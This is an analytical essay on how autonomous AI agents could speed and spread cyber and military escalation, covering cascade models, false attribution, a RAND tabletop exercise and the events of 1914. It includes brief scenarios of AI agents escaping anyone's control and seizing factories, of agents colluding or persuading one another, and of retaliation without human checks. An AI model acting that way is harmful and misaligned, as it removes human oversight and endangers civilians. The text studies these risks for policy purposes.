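AI's effect on the other terms is harder to judge. Lohn expects AI to reduce stealth by helping defenders investigate more alerts, but he also expects agents that need no remote instructions, which would give defenders less traffic to notice. The model is not very sensitive to stealth. If stealth falls from 0.2 to 0.05 while persistence stays at 0.9, the stakes threshold rises only from 0.47 to 0.50. The discount rate could matter more. A government that expects a rival's AI to overtake its own may care less about later gains. If it values them at 50% of present gains instead of 90%,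 its threshold falls to 0.20.

### When a cyberattack calms a crisis and when it starts a war

Being willing to use cyber capabilities when little is at stake is not always dangerous. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that the same cyber capabilities can calm one crisis and worsen another. They think cyber operations usually relieve pressure in relatively peaceful times.

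Their clearest example is from June 2019. After Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people. He allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently. The operation let a president under pressure to act respond without killing anyone. If the United States had been saving its access for a bigger war, it would not have had that option.

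Healey and Jervis describe three ways this relief could fail. Cyber conflict could become intense enough to spark a crisis of its own. A severe crisis with another cause could lead states to use more destructive cyber capabilities than they normally would. Finally, in the *escalation inversion*, the approach of war reverses the usual incentives and tempts each side to attack the other's networks early.

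The inversion occurs partly because cyber capabilities are short-lived. Healey and Jervis compare them to torpedoes that work in a shallow harbour like Pearl Harbor. If war seems inevitable, the owner of such a secret wants to use it before the enemy learns to counter it. They also quote a 2017 report by James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, and Richard Fontaine, which warned that each side might strike early for fear that the other was about to become less vulnerable.

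An attacker may also expect to get away with a cyberattack. In a survey by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage. Healey and Jervis worry that this apparent barrier between cyber operations and war will tempt an attacker to strike. If the attacker misjudges the victim during a grave crisis, the victim may respond with missiles.

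Past cyber operations support the calmer view, but Healey and Jervis point out that most of them took place while the major powers wanted to avoid war. This is a fair objection to relying on the record, and it means the escalation inversion remains largely a forecast. The inversion is most plausible when leaders already think war is likely, since a government that expects a crisis to pass has little reason to start a fight just to use a flaw before it loses its value.

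### Replacement against patching

Lohn suggests that AI might reduce the pressure to use cyber capabilities before they lose value. If attackers expect AI to get them into a network quickly whenever they need to, losing their current access matters less. They also have less reason to plant footholds during a crisis, when the other side could mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. Lohn acknowledges that AI could instead help defenders close flaws sooner, which would make attackers hurry. He calls his assessments preliminary and does not estimate which effect is larger.

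In Axelrod and Iliev's equation, a holder that loses its capability has nothing from then on. To add replacement, let $R$ be the probability that it finds an equally good capability, free of charge, by the next period. Its chance of having one then rises from $S$ to $S + (1-S)R$ if it acts now, and from $P$ to $P + (1-P)R$ if it waits. The rule becomes

$$s > wV(P-S)(1-R)$$

Replacement makes the capability more valuable, so $V$ rises, but the factor $1-R$ outweighs this and the stakes threshold falls. With $P$ and $R$ both at 0.9, the threshold is 0.19 instead of 0.47. So in this model replacement makes a holder less patient, as faster patching does, because someone who can easily find another flaw has less reason to save this one. The likely result is more cyberattacks over minor matters, and Lohn warns that more attacks raise the chance that one does more damage than intended.

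Lohn's claim about pressure concerns a different question, which is what a holder loses by waiting to see whether a crisis ends in war. Suppose that using the capability is worth $B$ if war is coming anyway, and that using it needlessly costs $H$. For simplicity, suppose too that it works as well on the first day of the war as it would today. Now let $P$ and $R$ refer to the length of the crisis, not a year. A holder that waits will have nothing when war begins with probability $(1-P)(1-R)$, and its strike threshold is

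$$\frac{H}{H + B(1-P)(1-R)}$$

With $B$ at 100 and $H$ at 10, both invented, the results are:

| Situation | P | R | Chance of having nothing | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow patching, no replacement | 0.9 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Fast patching, no replacement | 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 13% |
| Fast patching, some replacement | 0.3 | 0.5 | 35% | 22% |
| Fast patching, easy replacement | 0.3 | 0.9 | 7% | 59% |

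Fast patching makes the holder much quicker to strike, and a 50% chance of replacement offsets only a small part of that effect. Replacement outweighs the faster patching only when $R$ is above about 86%, which brings the chance of having nothing back below 10%. Lohn's argument therefore holds, but only if attackers are very confident of getting back in.

The length of the crisis makes a large difference. A flaw with a 30% chance of surviving a year has a 98% chance of surviving an average week. At that rate, the strike threshold in a one-week crisis would be about 81% even without replacement, so ordinary patching creates little pressure to strike. The danger comes from defenders who, alarmed by the crisis, install emergency updates, search for intruders or disconnect important systems. Agents that can search a whole network in minutes would speed up these precautions. The precautions are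 sensible, but an attacker who sees them begin may conclude that it will lose its access within hours.

An attacker's ability to replace flaws that defenders fix probably depends on how many flaws the system has. Suppose defenders remove half of them during a crisis, and the attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one that remains. If the system started with 1,000 flaws, 500 remain and the attacker is over 99% likely to find a replacement. If it started with ten, five remain and the attacker's chance is about 5%. Half the flaws survive in both cases, but the attacker is under almost no pressure to use its capability before losing it when there are many flaws, and under severe pressure when there are few.

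Common software still seems to have plenty of flaws. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosures was still rising in October 2026, and they cite earlier research that found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software, although flaws in the OpenBSD operating system did decline after years of audits. Attackers can also turn published fixes into new attacks, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's, and use them on systems that are slow to install the fixes. For now, Lohn's argument looks strongest for ordinary networks. If AI eventually removes most flaws, the few that remain will be the hardest to replace, and whoever holds them will have the most reason to use them quickly.

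Specialised military systems may already be in that position. A foothold inside an isolated command network might have taken years and an insider's help to obtain, and a new flaw in a web browser does not replace it. Lohn notes that attackers also need servers and false identities, which AI may not be able to create much faster. If the defender unplugs the network, more software flaws will not get the attacker back in.

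Holders will also differ in how well they can replace what they lose. A state with the best models and its own computers may feel little pressure to act early, while a weaker rival with one good foothold may feel a lot. Open-weight models narrow this gap. A holder that depends on a commercial model also has to worry that the developer could cut off its access during the crisis, when it most needs to find another way in.

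## How a local clash spreads among many holders

The clash between Aldia and Brenna involved two holders. If other states, firms and armed groups run agents on the same networks, some of those agents will detect the exchange, and a few may respond with hostile acts. For example, an agent might attack any machine that seems to be spreading the damage. Whether the clash fades or spreads depends on how many holders detect each act and how readily they respond.

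### When one act leads to more than one

Let $m$ be the number of holders who notice a hostile act, and $p$ the chance that each of them answers with another. The branching ratio is then

$$R = m \times p$$

With 8 observers and a 10% chance, $R$ is 0.8. The first act leads on average to 0.8 further acts, those lead to 0.64, and so on. Counting the first act, the average total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R} = 5$$

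If the chance rises to 15%, $R$ is 1.2 and the sum has no limit. That increase of five percentage points turns a clash that ends after about five acts into one that can keep growing.

At 15%, a chain can keep growing, but it often won't. There is a 27% chance that none of the eight observers responds to the first act, and about 65% of chains eventually die out on their own. Long chains are also possible when $R$ is below 1, since the average chain totals 20 acts at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, applies the same mathematics to sand piles, epidemics and bankruptcies, and notes that when $R$ is close to 1, most avalanches are small and a few are enormous. A few years of small, contained incidents would therefore be weak evidence that $R$ is well below 1.

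The formula counts each reply as one act, but a reply can include several. Brenna's agent disabled one machine and Aldia's disabled three. If an average reply consists of $k$ acts, $R$ becomes $m \times p \times k$, which can exceed 1 even with only two holders and nobody watching them.

### What speed adds

At an $R$ of 1.2, the expected number of acts in round 30 alone is $1.2^{30}$, or about 237. If a round takes ten seconds, the chain reaches round 30 in five minutes. If a round takes a day, it takes a month, and after three days the expected number is still below two acts a day. Both chains have the same $R$, but only the slow one gives governments time to find out what is happening and stop it.

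Speed alone does not change $R$. When $R$ is below 1, faster agents reach the end of the chain sooner. If $R$ is 0.8 and each round takes ten seconds, at least 89% of chains end within 100 seconds.

Removing the human check can both make agents faster and raise $R$. Suppose that each of eight agents, left alone, would respond to 20% of hostile acts, and that people with enough time would stop half of those responses. $R$ is then 0.8 with the check and 1.6 without it. If $R$ is 1.6 and each round takes ten seconds, the chain passes 237 acts a round within two minutes. In some cases, people would stop fewer than half of the responses. After the stray bombs of August 1940, people had time to think and still chose to retaliate.

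### What limits the growth

All these values of $R$ are illustrative, and no real chain grows forever. Round 30 can only contain 237 acts if enough holders still have something to attack with. Suppose that each holder can act just once, and that each act reaches a few holders at random in a large population. A standard result from epidemiology then implies that a chain with an $R$ of 1.2 that takes off will stop after involving about 31% of the holders, because more and more acts reach holders who have already acted. With an $R$ of 2, it involves about 80%. If agents can act repeatedly, the chain would continue for longer, until they run out of drones or ways into their opponents' networks.

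Changes in behaviour can also slow a chain. Bouchaud gives the example of people taking precautions as a very contagious virus spreads, which lowers $R$, perhaps below 1. Then they become complacent and $R$ rises again, so the epidemic may hover around the critical value. Holders might similarly tighten the rules for their agents after a scare and loosen them in quiet years. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that $R$ will settle far below 1.

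People can change their habits over the weeks of an epidemic, but in a chain that lasts five minutes, only instructions that holders wrote beforehand can change what the agents do. Some of those instructions make the spread worse. For example, an agent that raises its own alert level during an attack might go from a 10% chance of responding to 15%. If all eight observers did this, $R$ would rise from 0.8 to 1.2.

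### More holders, more meetings

Additional holders can increase the number of observers, and they also create more opportunities for a first hostile act. With $n$ holders there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Suppose each pair has a 0.1% chance per year of an accident in which one holder's agent attacks the other's without anyone intending it. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is $1 - 0.999^{\text{pairs}}$:

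| Holders | Pairs | Chance of an accident if all pairs meet | Chance if each holder meets at most five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 45 | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99.3% | 22% |

Going from 10 holders to 100 multiplies the number of pairs that meet by 110 if every holder meets every other, but only by 10 if each holder meets just five neighbours.

Drone swarms are closer to the last column, because they have to be within range of each other. Agents on computer networks can in principle meet anyone's agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments, where agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. In an open environment, an agent may be unable to identify whose agents it is dealing with, so its holder could not count the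 pairs that the holder belongs to.

Assuming every pair is equally risky is probably too pessimistic. Two companies' purchasing agents have little to fight about, so 0.1% a year seems much too high for them. The most dangerous pairs are rivals who would have faced each other anyway, so the average risk per pair should fall as more holders join. Assuming every holder is equally likely to respond to a clash is probably too pessimistic as well, because most have no stake in a distant quarrel, although alliances and false attribution can give them one.

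The assumption of independence matters even more. With 100 holders and independent risks, there are about five accidents a year on average. Suppose instead that every accident comes from a single fault in software that everyone uses, which appears once in a thousand years and sets off every pair at once. Each pair's risk is still 0.1% a year, and the long-run average is still about five accidents a year. But the chance of any accident in a given year falls from 99.3% to 0.1%, and when the fault does appear, all 4,950 pairs have accidents at once.

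Reality presumably lies in between. If half of each pair's risk comes from the shared fault, the chance of at least one accident each year is still 92%, and in roughly one year in 2,000, every pair has one. With shared faults, holders therefore have fewer small accidents to learn from, and the disasters that do happen are much worse.

### Estimates from markets

Hostile acts between agents are too rare, and too often secret, for anyone to measure $R$ from them. Financial researchers have tried to measure the same branching ratio for price changes. They use a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. As long as the ratio is below 1, it also equals the share of price changes that earlier ones triggered. At 0.75, for example, each change with an outside cause leads to three more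 on average, so three in every four changes are triggered.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied the method to 24 million price changes in the E-Mini, the futures contract at the centre of the flash crash. They fitted the model to 10- to 30-minute windows between 1998 and 2010. Their estimate rose from about 0.3 before mid-2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 onward, which they linked to the spread of automated trading.

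Filimonov and Sornette also compared two price falls in 2010. On 27 April, a downgrade of Greek debt caused a fall of similar size to the flash crash, but their estimate did not change. On 6 May, the day of the flash crash, it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the worst moment. It was already above its usual range by 2:30 p.m., and they hoped that such readings could warn of a crash. One success is weak evidence for a warning system, especially since 5% of ordinary readings also exceed that range.

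Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, reached a very different conclusion about the same contract. They allowed the influence of a price change to fade over days instead of minutes, and found a branching ratio close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. By their account, automation had made reactions faster without making the market more self-exciting, and the shortest delay between one change and the next had fallen roughly exponentially.

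To explain the disagreement, Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial price changes with the ratio fixed at 1 and only the reaction times shrinking. When they analysed these with the 2012 method, the estimates were below 1 and rose steadily, much like the published ones. A reaction an hour later falls outside the method's 30-minute window, so it is counted as outside news. As reactions speed up, more of them fall inside the window and the estimate rises.

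Filimonov and Sornette replied the same year in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), showing that a long window has the opposite problem. They simulated busy and quiet periods in which no event triggered any other, so the true ratio was zero. The fitted ratio came out near 1 because the model fitted a busy period as a long chain of triggered events. They rejected the claim that markets always operate near 1 and kept their own estimate of 0.7 to 0.8.

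The dispute is still open. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) applies the method to chat messages and reports that later market studies rejected a ratio of 1 once they let the rate of outside events vary. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) estimates a ratio of 0.75 for Bitcoin prices, and *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) estimates about 0.80 for data messages from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

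More data may not settle the matter. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, proves that slow reactions and outside events leave almost the same trace, which limits how precisely any finite record can determine the ratio. The way exchanges publish prices adds another error. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, examined eight US shares and found that about half the recorded price changes involved states lasting under a millisecond, many of which appear because quotes from different exchanges arrive at slightly different times. These short-lived states make triggering within one second look about three times as strong as it is.

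The two sides agree that short-term triggering, within about half an hour, increased as trading became automated. Short-term triggering is what matters for machine-speed conflict, because slower reactions leave time for a human check. If $R$ counts only the replies that come before people can intervene, automation can raise it from below 1 to above 1 just by making replies arrive in ten seconds instead of a day, even if no holder becomes more aggressive.

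It is less clear whether stress raises the ratio. The 2010 readings suggest that it can, but *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) found almost no difference between calm and stressed periods across 2,787 electricity contracts. The average difference was 0.0025, and the ratio was close to the critical value in both.

None of these figures estimates $R$ for weapons or cyber agents, where it would also be hard to measure. A government that sees a dozen intrusions in an hour would struggle to tell whether each one provoked the next or whether they all came from unrelated attackers using a flaw published that morning. Ordering its own agents to stop retaliating might end the attacks if they were a chain, but would not if the attackers were unrelated.

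### Many holders, one model

The calculation of $R$ so far has treated the observers' decisions as independent, which is doubtful if several holders have downloaded the same open-weight model. Suppose all eight observers run copies of it, and there is a 10% chance that the model misclassifies a particular kind of act as an attack on its holder. Then there is a 10% chance that all eight respond and a 90% chance that none do. The average number of responses is still 0.8, so $R$ looks safe.

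But copies that misread the first act will probably misread the replies too. In one incident out of ten, $R$ is then effectively 8, and the third round contains 512 acts if there are enough holders. At ten seconds a round, the three rounds take half a minute. In the other nine incidents, nothing happens. Someone who estimated $R$ from a handful of past incidents could easily have seen only the quiet ones.

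Real copies would be less alike than this, because holders give them different instructions, tools and data, and some retrain them. But even models from different developers may make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts would leave about 85% of a single model's error variance.

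This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks. The study measured error as the difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so the errors include chance as well as mistakes. Three perfect forecasters who each gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the measured excess agreement between models can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline for what independent models would do. Many models get the hard questions wrong, which is enough to make them agree.

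The choice of baseline hardly matters for the size of a cascade. If eight agents misread an ambiguous signal, they all respond, whether the cause is a shared defect or a signal that would have misled anyone. The baseline matters more for choosing a remedy because, as in the simulated market, mixing models does little to help when a signal misleads them all.

Holders may not choose variety even where it would help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off, because the failures become correlated. The delegation game has the same structure. A more hopeful finding in the same literature is that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. For such tasks, holders can use different models without losing accuracy.

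Agents' behaviour can also become correlated because they watch each other. In Nagaraj and Lee's theory of fleets of financial agents, an agent becomes more likely to act when others do, which multiplies the harm from a shared error. If agents defer to each other more under stress, their behaviour becomes correlated even without a common fault. Six warnings that appear independent might then come from one agent's mistake that the other five repeated.

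Nagaraj and Lee add that a compromised agent might persuade other agents to act, as well as infecting them through a technical connection, so separating their networks may not contain the problem. They also describe a widely used AI model as an attractive target, because in their analysis the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents running it, while the effort needed to find one way to fool them stays the same. An open-weight model seems especially exposed, since anyone can search a private copy for weaknesses without alerting the model's users.

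$R$ may also change as agents gain experience. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, cites work by Hammond and colleagues on the risks of multi-agent systems and argues that agents that learn from and adapt to one another can develop behaviour that nobody programmed. He points to pricing programs involved in collusion scandals. Military agents might learn to leave each other alone, or they might learn that replying quickly gives them an advantage. A holder that measured its agents' behaviour last year would not necessarily know which of these they have learned since.

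A shared model could calm a crisis in one respect, because copies may predict each other better. If Brenna's agent had known that Aldia's ran the same model, it could have predicted Aldia's reaction by considering how it would itself react to losing a machine that carried control traffic. It might then have blocked the scan instead of disabling the machine. To make that prediction, it would also have needed to know something about Aldia's instructions. Brenna's engineers, for example, wrote its rule about three losses, so Aldia could not have learned that rule from a copy of the model.

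Better prediction can also encourage an attack, because an agent that correctly foresees a strike by its counterpart has a stronger reason to strike first. Similar judgment may not be enough to keep the peace. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, fear can cause conflict even when the two sides' estimates barely differ. Two copies of an agent would still form slightly different estimates if they received data from different sensors.

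## Third parties, false attribution and interlocking commitments

If only Aldia and Brenna field autonomous agents, each knows where an attack came from, but neither can be sure once a third actor fields them too. The third actor can provoke the other two into fighting, or attack one through the other's machines so that the wrong side is blamed. When these actors have allies, a defensive move by one can oblige several others to act, including some that had no part in the original dispute.

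### Wars that an outsider starts

In a *catalytic war*, a third party provokes two others into fighting each other. When Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* appeared in 1962, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. No such war happened, and many considered the idea unworkable. Johnson, in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that it has become more plausible because an outsider no longer needs a nuclear weapon and only has to convince one nuclear state that another is about to attack.

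*Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a shorter version of his argument published by the Modern War Institute, opens with a real case from 2016. A site called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and Israel's defence ministry had to explain that the story was fiction. The hoax fooled a minister but led to nothing worse than a veiled threat, so it's weak evidence that a hoax could start a war.

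Leaders have less time to make inquiries in Johnson's invented scenarios. In one, an outsider floods social media and open intelligence platforms with fake satellite images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move, and that country's rival strikes first. In a "double-sided" attack, the outsider hits both countries and makes each blame the other. Johnson accepts that either country might expose the forgery or reassure the other through a back channel. But leaders in a crisis already expect the worst of their rival, which makes them less likely to investigate properly.

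Schelling wrote in 1960, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He argued that a third party's mischief, likewise, can produce a full-scale war only if somebody sees such a large advantage in striking quickly that they don't stop to find out who attacked. One of his examples was Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, in which bombs from Egypt hit Washington and the Americans retaliate against Russia because somebody has to decide within minutes.

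This is a good reason to doubt that an outsider could easily start a nuclear war between states with secure forces. It's less reassuring about autonomous agents, because whoever gives a standing order to disable any machine that attacks makes that decision before there is any evidence to check.

### Five holders in twelve seconds

Suppose Corra, an armed group fighting Aldia's government, has spent a month taking over computers at a university in Brenna. Dunmar is Brenna's treaty ally and Ersta is Aldia's, and both allies have given their agents standing orders.

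- *0 seconds.* Corra's agent uses the university's computers to attack an electricity substation in Aldia.
- *2 seconds.* Aldia's agent traces the attack to the university. It has the right address, but it records Brenna as the attacker.
- *3 seconds.* Aldia's agent disables the university's router. A port in Brenna uses the same router, and its cranes stop.
- *5 seconds.* Brenna's agent traces the attack on the port to Aldia, disables the servers it came from and alerts Dunmar.
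- *8 seconds.* Dunmar's agent, as the treaty requires, cuts Aldia off from a satellite link that Dunmar operates.
- *12 seconds.* Ersta's coastal defences use Aldia's share of that link. Ersta's agent classifies the loss as an attack by Dunmar and responds.

Corra has done nothing since the attack on the substation, and Dunmar and Ersta, which had no dispute with each other, are now fighting.

Slower attribution would have stopped the chain of events at the third second. Aldia's agent could have protected the substation equally well by blocking all traffic from the university instead of disabling the router. Aldia could then have taken a day to establish who was behind the attack. One phone call to the university would probably have led somebody to the hijacked computers.

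Better attribution would not have helped much after the false one that started the chain, because the later attributions that kept it going were correct. Aldia had attacked the port, as a week of investigation in Brenna would have confirmed, and Dunmar had cut the link. A delay at these later steps could still have been useful, but only by giving Aldia time to apologise and Dunmar time to explain, and only if the other side believed them.

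Where blocking works, it lets a defender respond at machine speed without first deciding who attacked. It does little against an intruder already inside the network, and nothing against a drone swarm overhead.

### What an address proves

The value of a traced address depends on how many other holders could have used it. Suppose that Brenna attacks Aldia's networks twice a year. Suppose too that $k$ other holders each attack Aldia once a year and route a tenth of their attacks through Brenna. If Aldia traces an attack to a machine in Brenna, the probability that Brenna launched it is

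$$\frac{2}{2 + 0.1k}$$

The chance that the address points to the real attacker is 80% with five other holders, 50% with 20, and 17% with 100. A rule to retaliate against the party at that address might be defensible with five other holders, but with 100 it would hit the wrong party five times out of six.

The share of attacks that pass through Brenna won't stay at a tenth, either. If others learn that Aldia automatically retaliates against the address an attack comes from, anyone who wants to hurt Brenna has a reason to attack Aldia through Brenna. Corra can then use Aldia's agents as a weapon without owning anything nearly as powerful.

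Besides checking the address an attack came from, investigators can compare its code, methods and targets with those of earlier attacks, and governments can ask their spies. Most of this takes days or weeks. Some of this evidence may also become less informative as actors adopt the same open-weight models, because a distinctive method would then identify the model but not who was running it.

### An attack of unknown origin

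*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise on how US officials might handle such an attack. RAND ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with different players each time. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

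In the first half, a cyberattack has taken over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The agents, whose goals are unknown, are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to seize factories.

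The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| An AI agent outside anyone's control | Lock down networks worldwide before it spreads | Essential partner |

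The players saw these options as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely on shutting down networks. If China was innocent, mobilising against it would create a second crisis and drive away a partner needed to end the first.

The players used the term "no-regret" options for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Like Aldia's option of blocking the university's traffic, these steps limit damage without accusing anyone.

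The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. They worried that other states would take advantage of the confusion, and wanted ways to deter them. Moves to deter an opportunist could easily look threatening to a state that had nothing to do with the attack.

The exercise was designed to find out what officials would want to know and have ready, and it can't show how often they would blame the wrong country. Smith and colleagues adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and their findings come from observers' notes on what people said. The players also had advantages that Aldia lacked. They could argue before anyone acted, they received the correct attribution after a week, and none of their own agents had struck back before the meeting started.

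In every run, players wanted a back channel to China set up in advance for this kind of emergency. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues similarly found that international cooperation was necessary but that negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun. Governments also had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share, so a state trying to identify an attacker may depend on a company with reasons to say little.

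### July 1914

The First World War, the classic example of commitments pulling in one country after another, began with an attack by a small group. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Members of Serbian military intelligence had helped arm him. Austria-Hungary held the Serbian state responsible, and historians still disagree about how much Serbia's government knew.

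In 1914, a Balkan war drew in five great powers within a week. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered its whole army to mobilise on 30 July. Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, declared war on Russia on 1 August and on Russia's ally France on 3 August. German troops entered Belgium the next day, and Britain, which had guaranteed Belgian neutrality, declared war on Germany.

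Mobilisation meant calling up millions of reservists and moving them to the frontiers on thousands of trains, according to timetables that took years to prepare. Germany planned to defeat France before the slower Russian army was ready, so each day Germany waited while Russia mobilised put the plan at risk. The plan also required German troops to attack the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilisation, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait. Schelling describes this machinery as hard and dangerous to stop once it was moving, in a passage from *Arms and Influence* reproduced in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026).

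Two monarchs tried to stop or redirect mobilisation in 1914. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II withdrew an order for general mobilisation after a message from the German emperor, and settled for a partial one against Austria-Hungary. His generals objected that a partial mobilisation would disrupt any later general one, and the next day he agreed to general mobilisation. On 1 August the emperor, briefly hoping that Britain and France would stay out, asked to send the German army only east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him it was impossible. After the war the general who had run the railway section published a book arguing that his staff could have done it.

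A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969) is the best-known argument that these plans carried Europe into war. Other historians hold that leaders chose it. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders pushed Austria-Hungary towards war with Serbia, knowing this risked war with Russia and France. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), argued that statesmen on both sides understood what mobilisation would lead to and did not lose control of events.

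Much evidence supports this second view. Moltke had favoured an early war since at least 1912, because he expected Russia to grow stronger. The German chancellor delayed Germany's mobilisation until Russia had ordered its own, so that Russia would look like the aggressor. Germany also rejected the conference Britain proposed on 26 July. Much the same powers, with similar plans and alliances, had got through the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 without fighting each other. Austria-Hungary and Russia reinforced their armies near their common border in the winter of 1912–13 and later stood them down.

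Leaders' choices seem to better explain why there was a war at all. The timetables better explain why it spread so far in a week and why attempts to limit it failed. They also affected the leaders' choices, since a leader who believes that waiting a day could lose the war will accept risks he would otherwise refuse.

The events of 1914 support both sides of the argument about autonomous agents. If leaders chose the war, the interlocking plans alone did not produce it, and governments that want peace might manage such plans safely, but they would need time to do so. The Tsar hesitated for a day, while nobody in Dunmar or Ersta had a chance to hesitate. If the treaty partners let their agents carry out their obligations automatically, they would have a timetable like those of 1914, but nobody would be able to refuse to start it.

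### Proxies and patrons

Many local conflicts during the Cold War could have drawn the superpowers into direct war with each other, but none did. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. The two governments could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Proxy forces also made their own decisions, so the superpower backing them could disown an attack or quietly restrain the attacker.

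Autonomous agents could reduce this slack. If a patron supplies the agents, the data links and the computers they run on, it will struggle to deny involvement in the attack. Kempkey and colleagues also expect AI to shorten decision times and fill crises with false information. They calculate the chance that smaller conflicts lead to a great-power war by multiplying four terms: how often such conflicts occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often efforts to de-escalate fail.

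Because of the last term, a good record of crisis management is only limited reassurance. If crisis management has worked 99% of the time and faster agents reduced that to 95%, it would still look very reliable, but the chance of a great-power war would be five times as high.

These percentages are invented, and Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate how large the change would be. They judge it somewhat likely that proxy wars and alliances will become more dangerous in this way, but acknowledge that deniable proxies or better crisis-management technology could limit the effect. They also find that there are now more places where it could happen. India and Pakistan have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, and six outside states are involved in Sudan. One widely used dataset recorded 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

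### Do more holders make war more likely?

Scholars have long debated whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war more or less likely. *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996) shows why theory alone can't settle the question for deliberate war. A model may predict that each country becomes more cautious as more of them acquire nuclear weapons, but whether the total risk rises or falls depends on how much more cautious they become.

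For example, suppose that five nuclear powers each have a 1% chance per year of starting a deliberate nuclear war, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

With ten powers, each more cautious than before, the total chance could rise or fall. It rises to 5.8% if each country's chance falls to 0.6%, but drops to 3.9% if each country's chance falls to 0.4%. No theory of international politics is precise enough to distinguish 0.6% from 0.4%, and Brito and Intriligator conclude that people should treat the formal debate with caution.

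They think accidents and other inadvertent behaviour probably account for most of the effect of proliferation on the risk of nuclear war. Fear of retaliation doesn't make equipment more reliable, so there is less reason to expect each country's risk of starting a war by accident to fall as more countries acquire nuclear weapons. If each has a 0.5% chance of doing so, going from five countries to ten raises the total risk from 2.5% to 4.9%. That increase could outweigh any gain from greater caution.

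An earlier model by the same two researchers implied that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation* found that these results depended on questionable assumptions about when a state would attack and what a nuclear war would be like.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was the best-known optimist about the spread of nuclear weapons. He argued that a country can deter an attack with just a few weapons that would survive it, because no leader can expect to gain from a war that might destroy their own country. According to Knopf's *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, optimists see virtually no risk of a nuclear detonation if more countries get the bomb. They also expect deterrence to prevent major conventional wars, and many would welcome the bomb's spread to selected countries.

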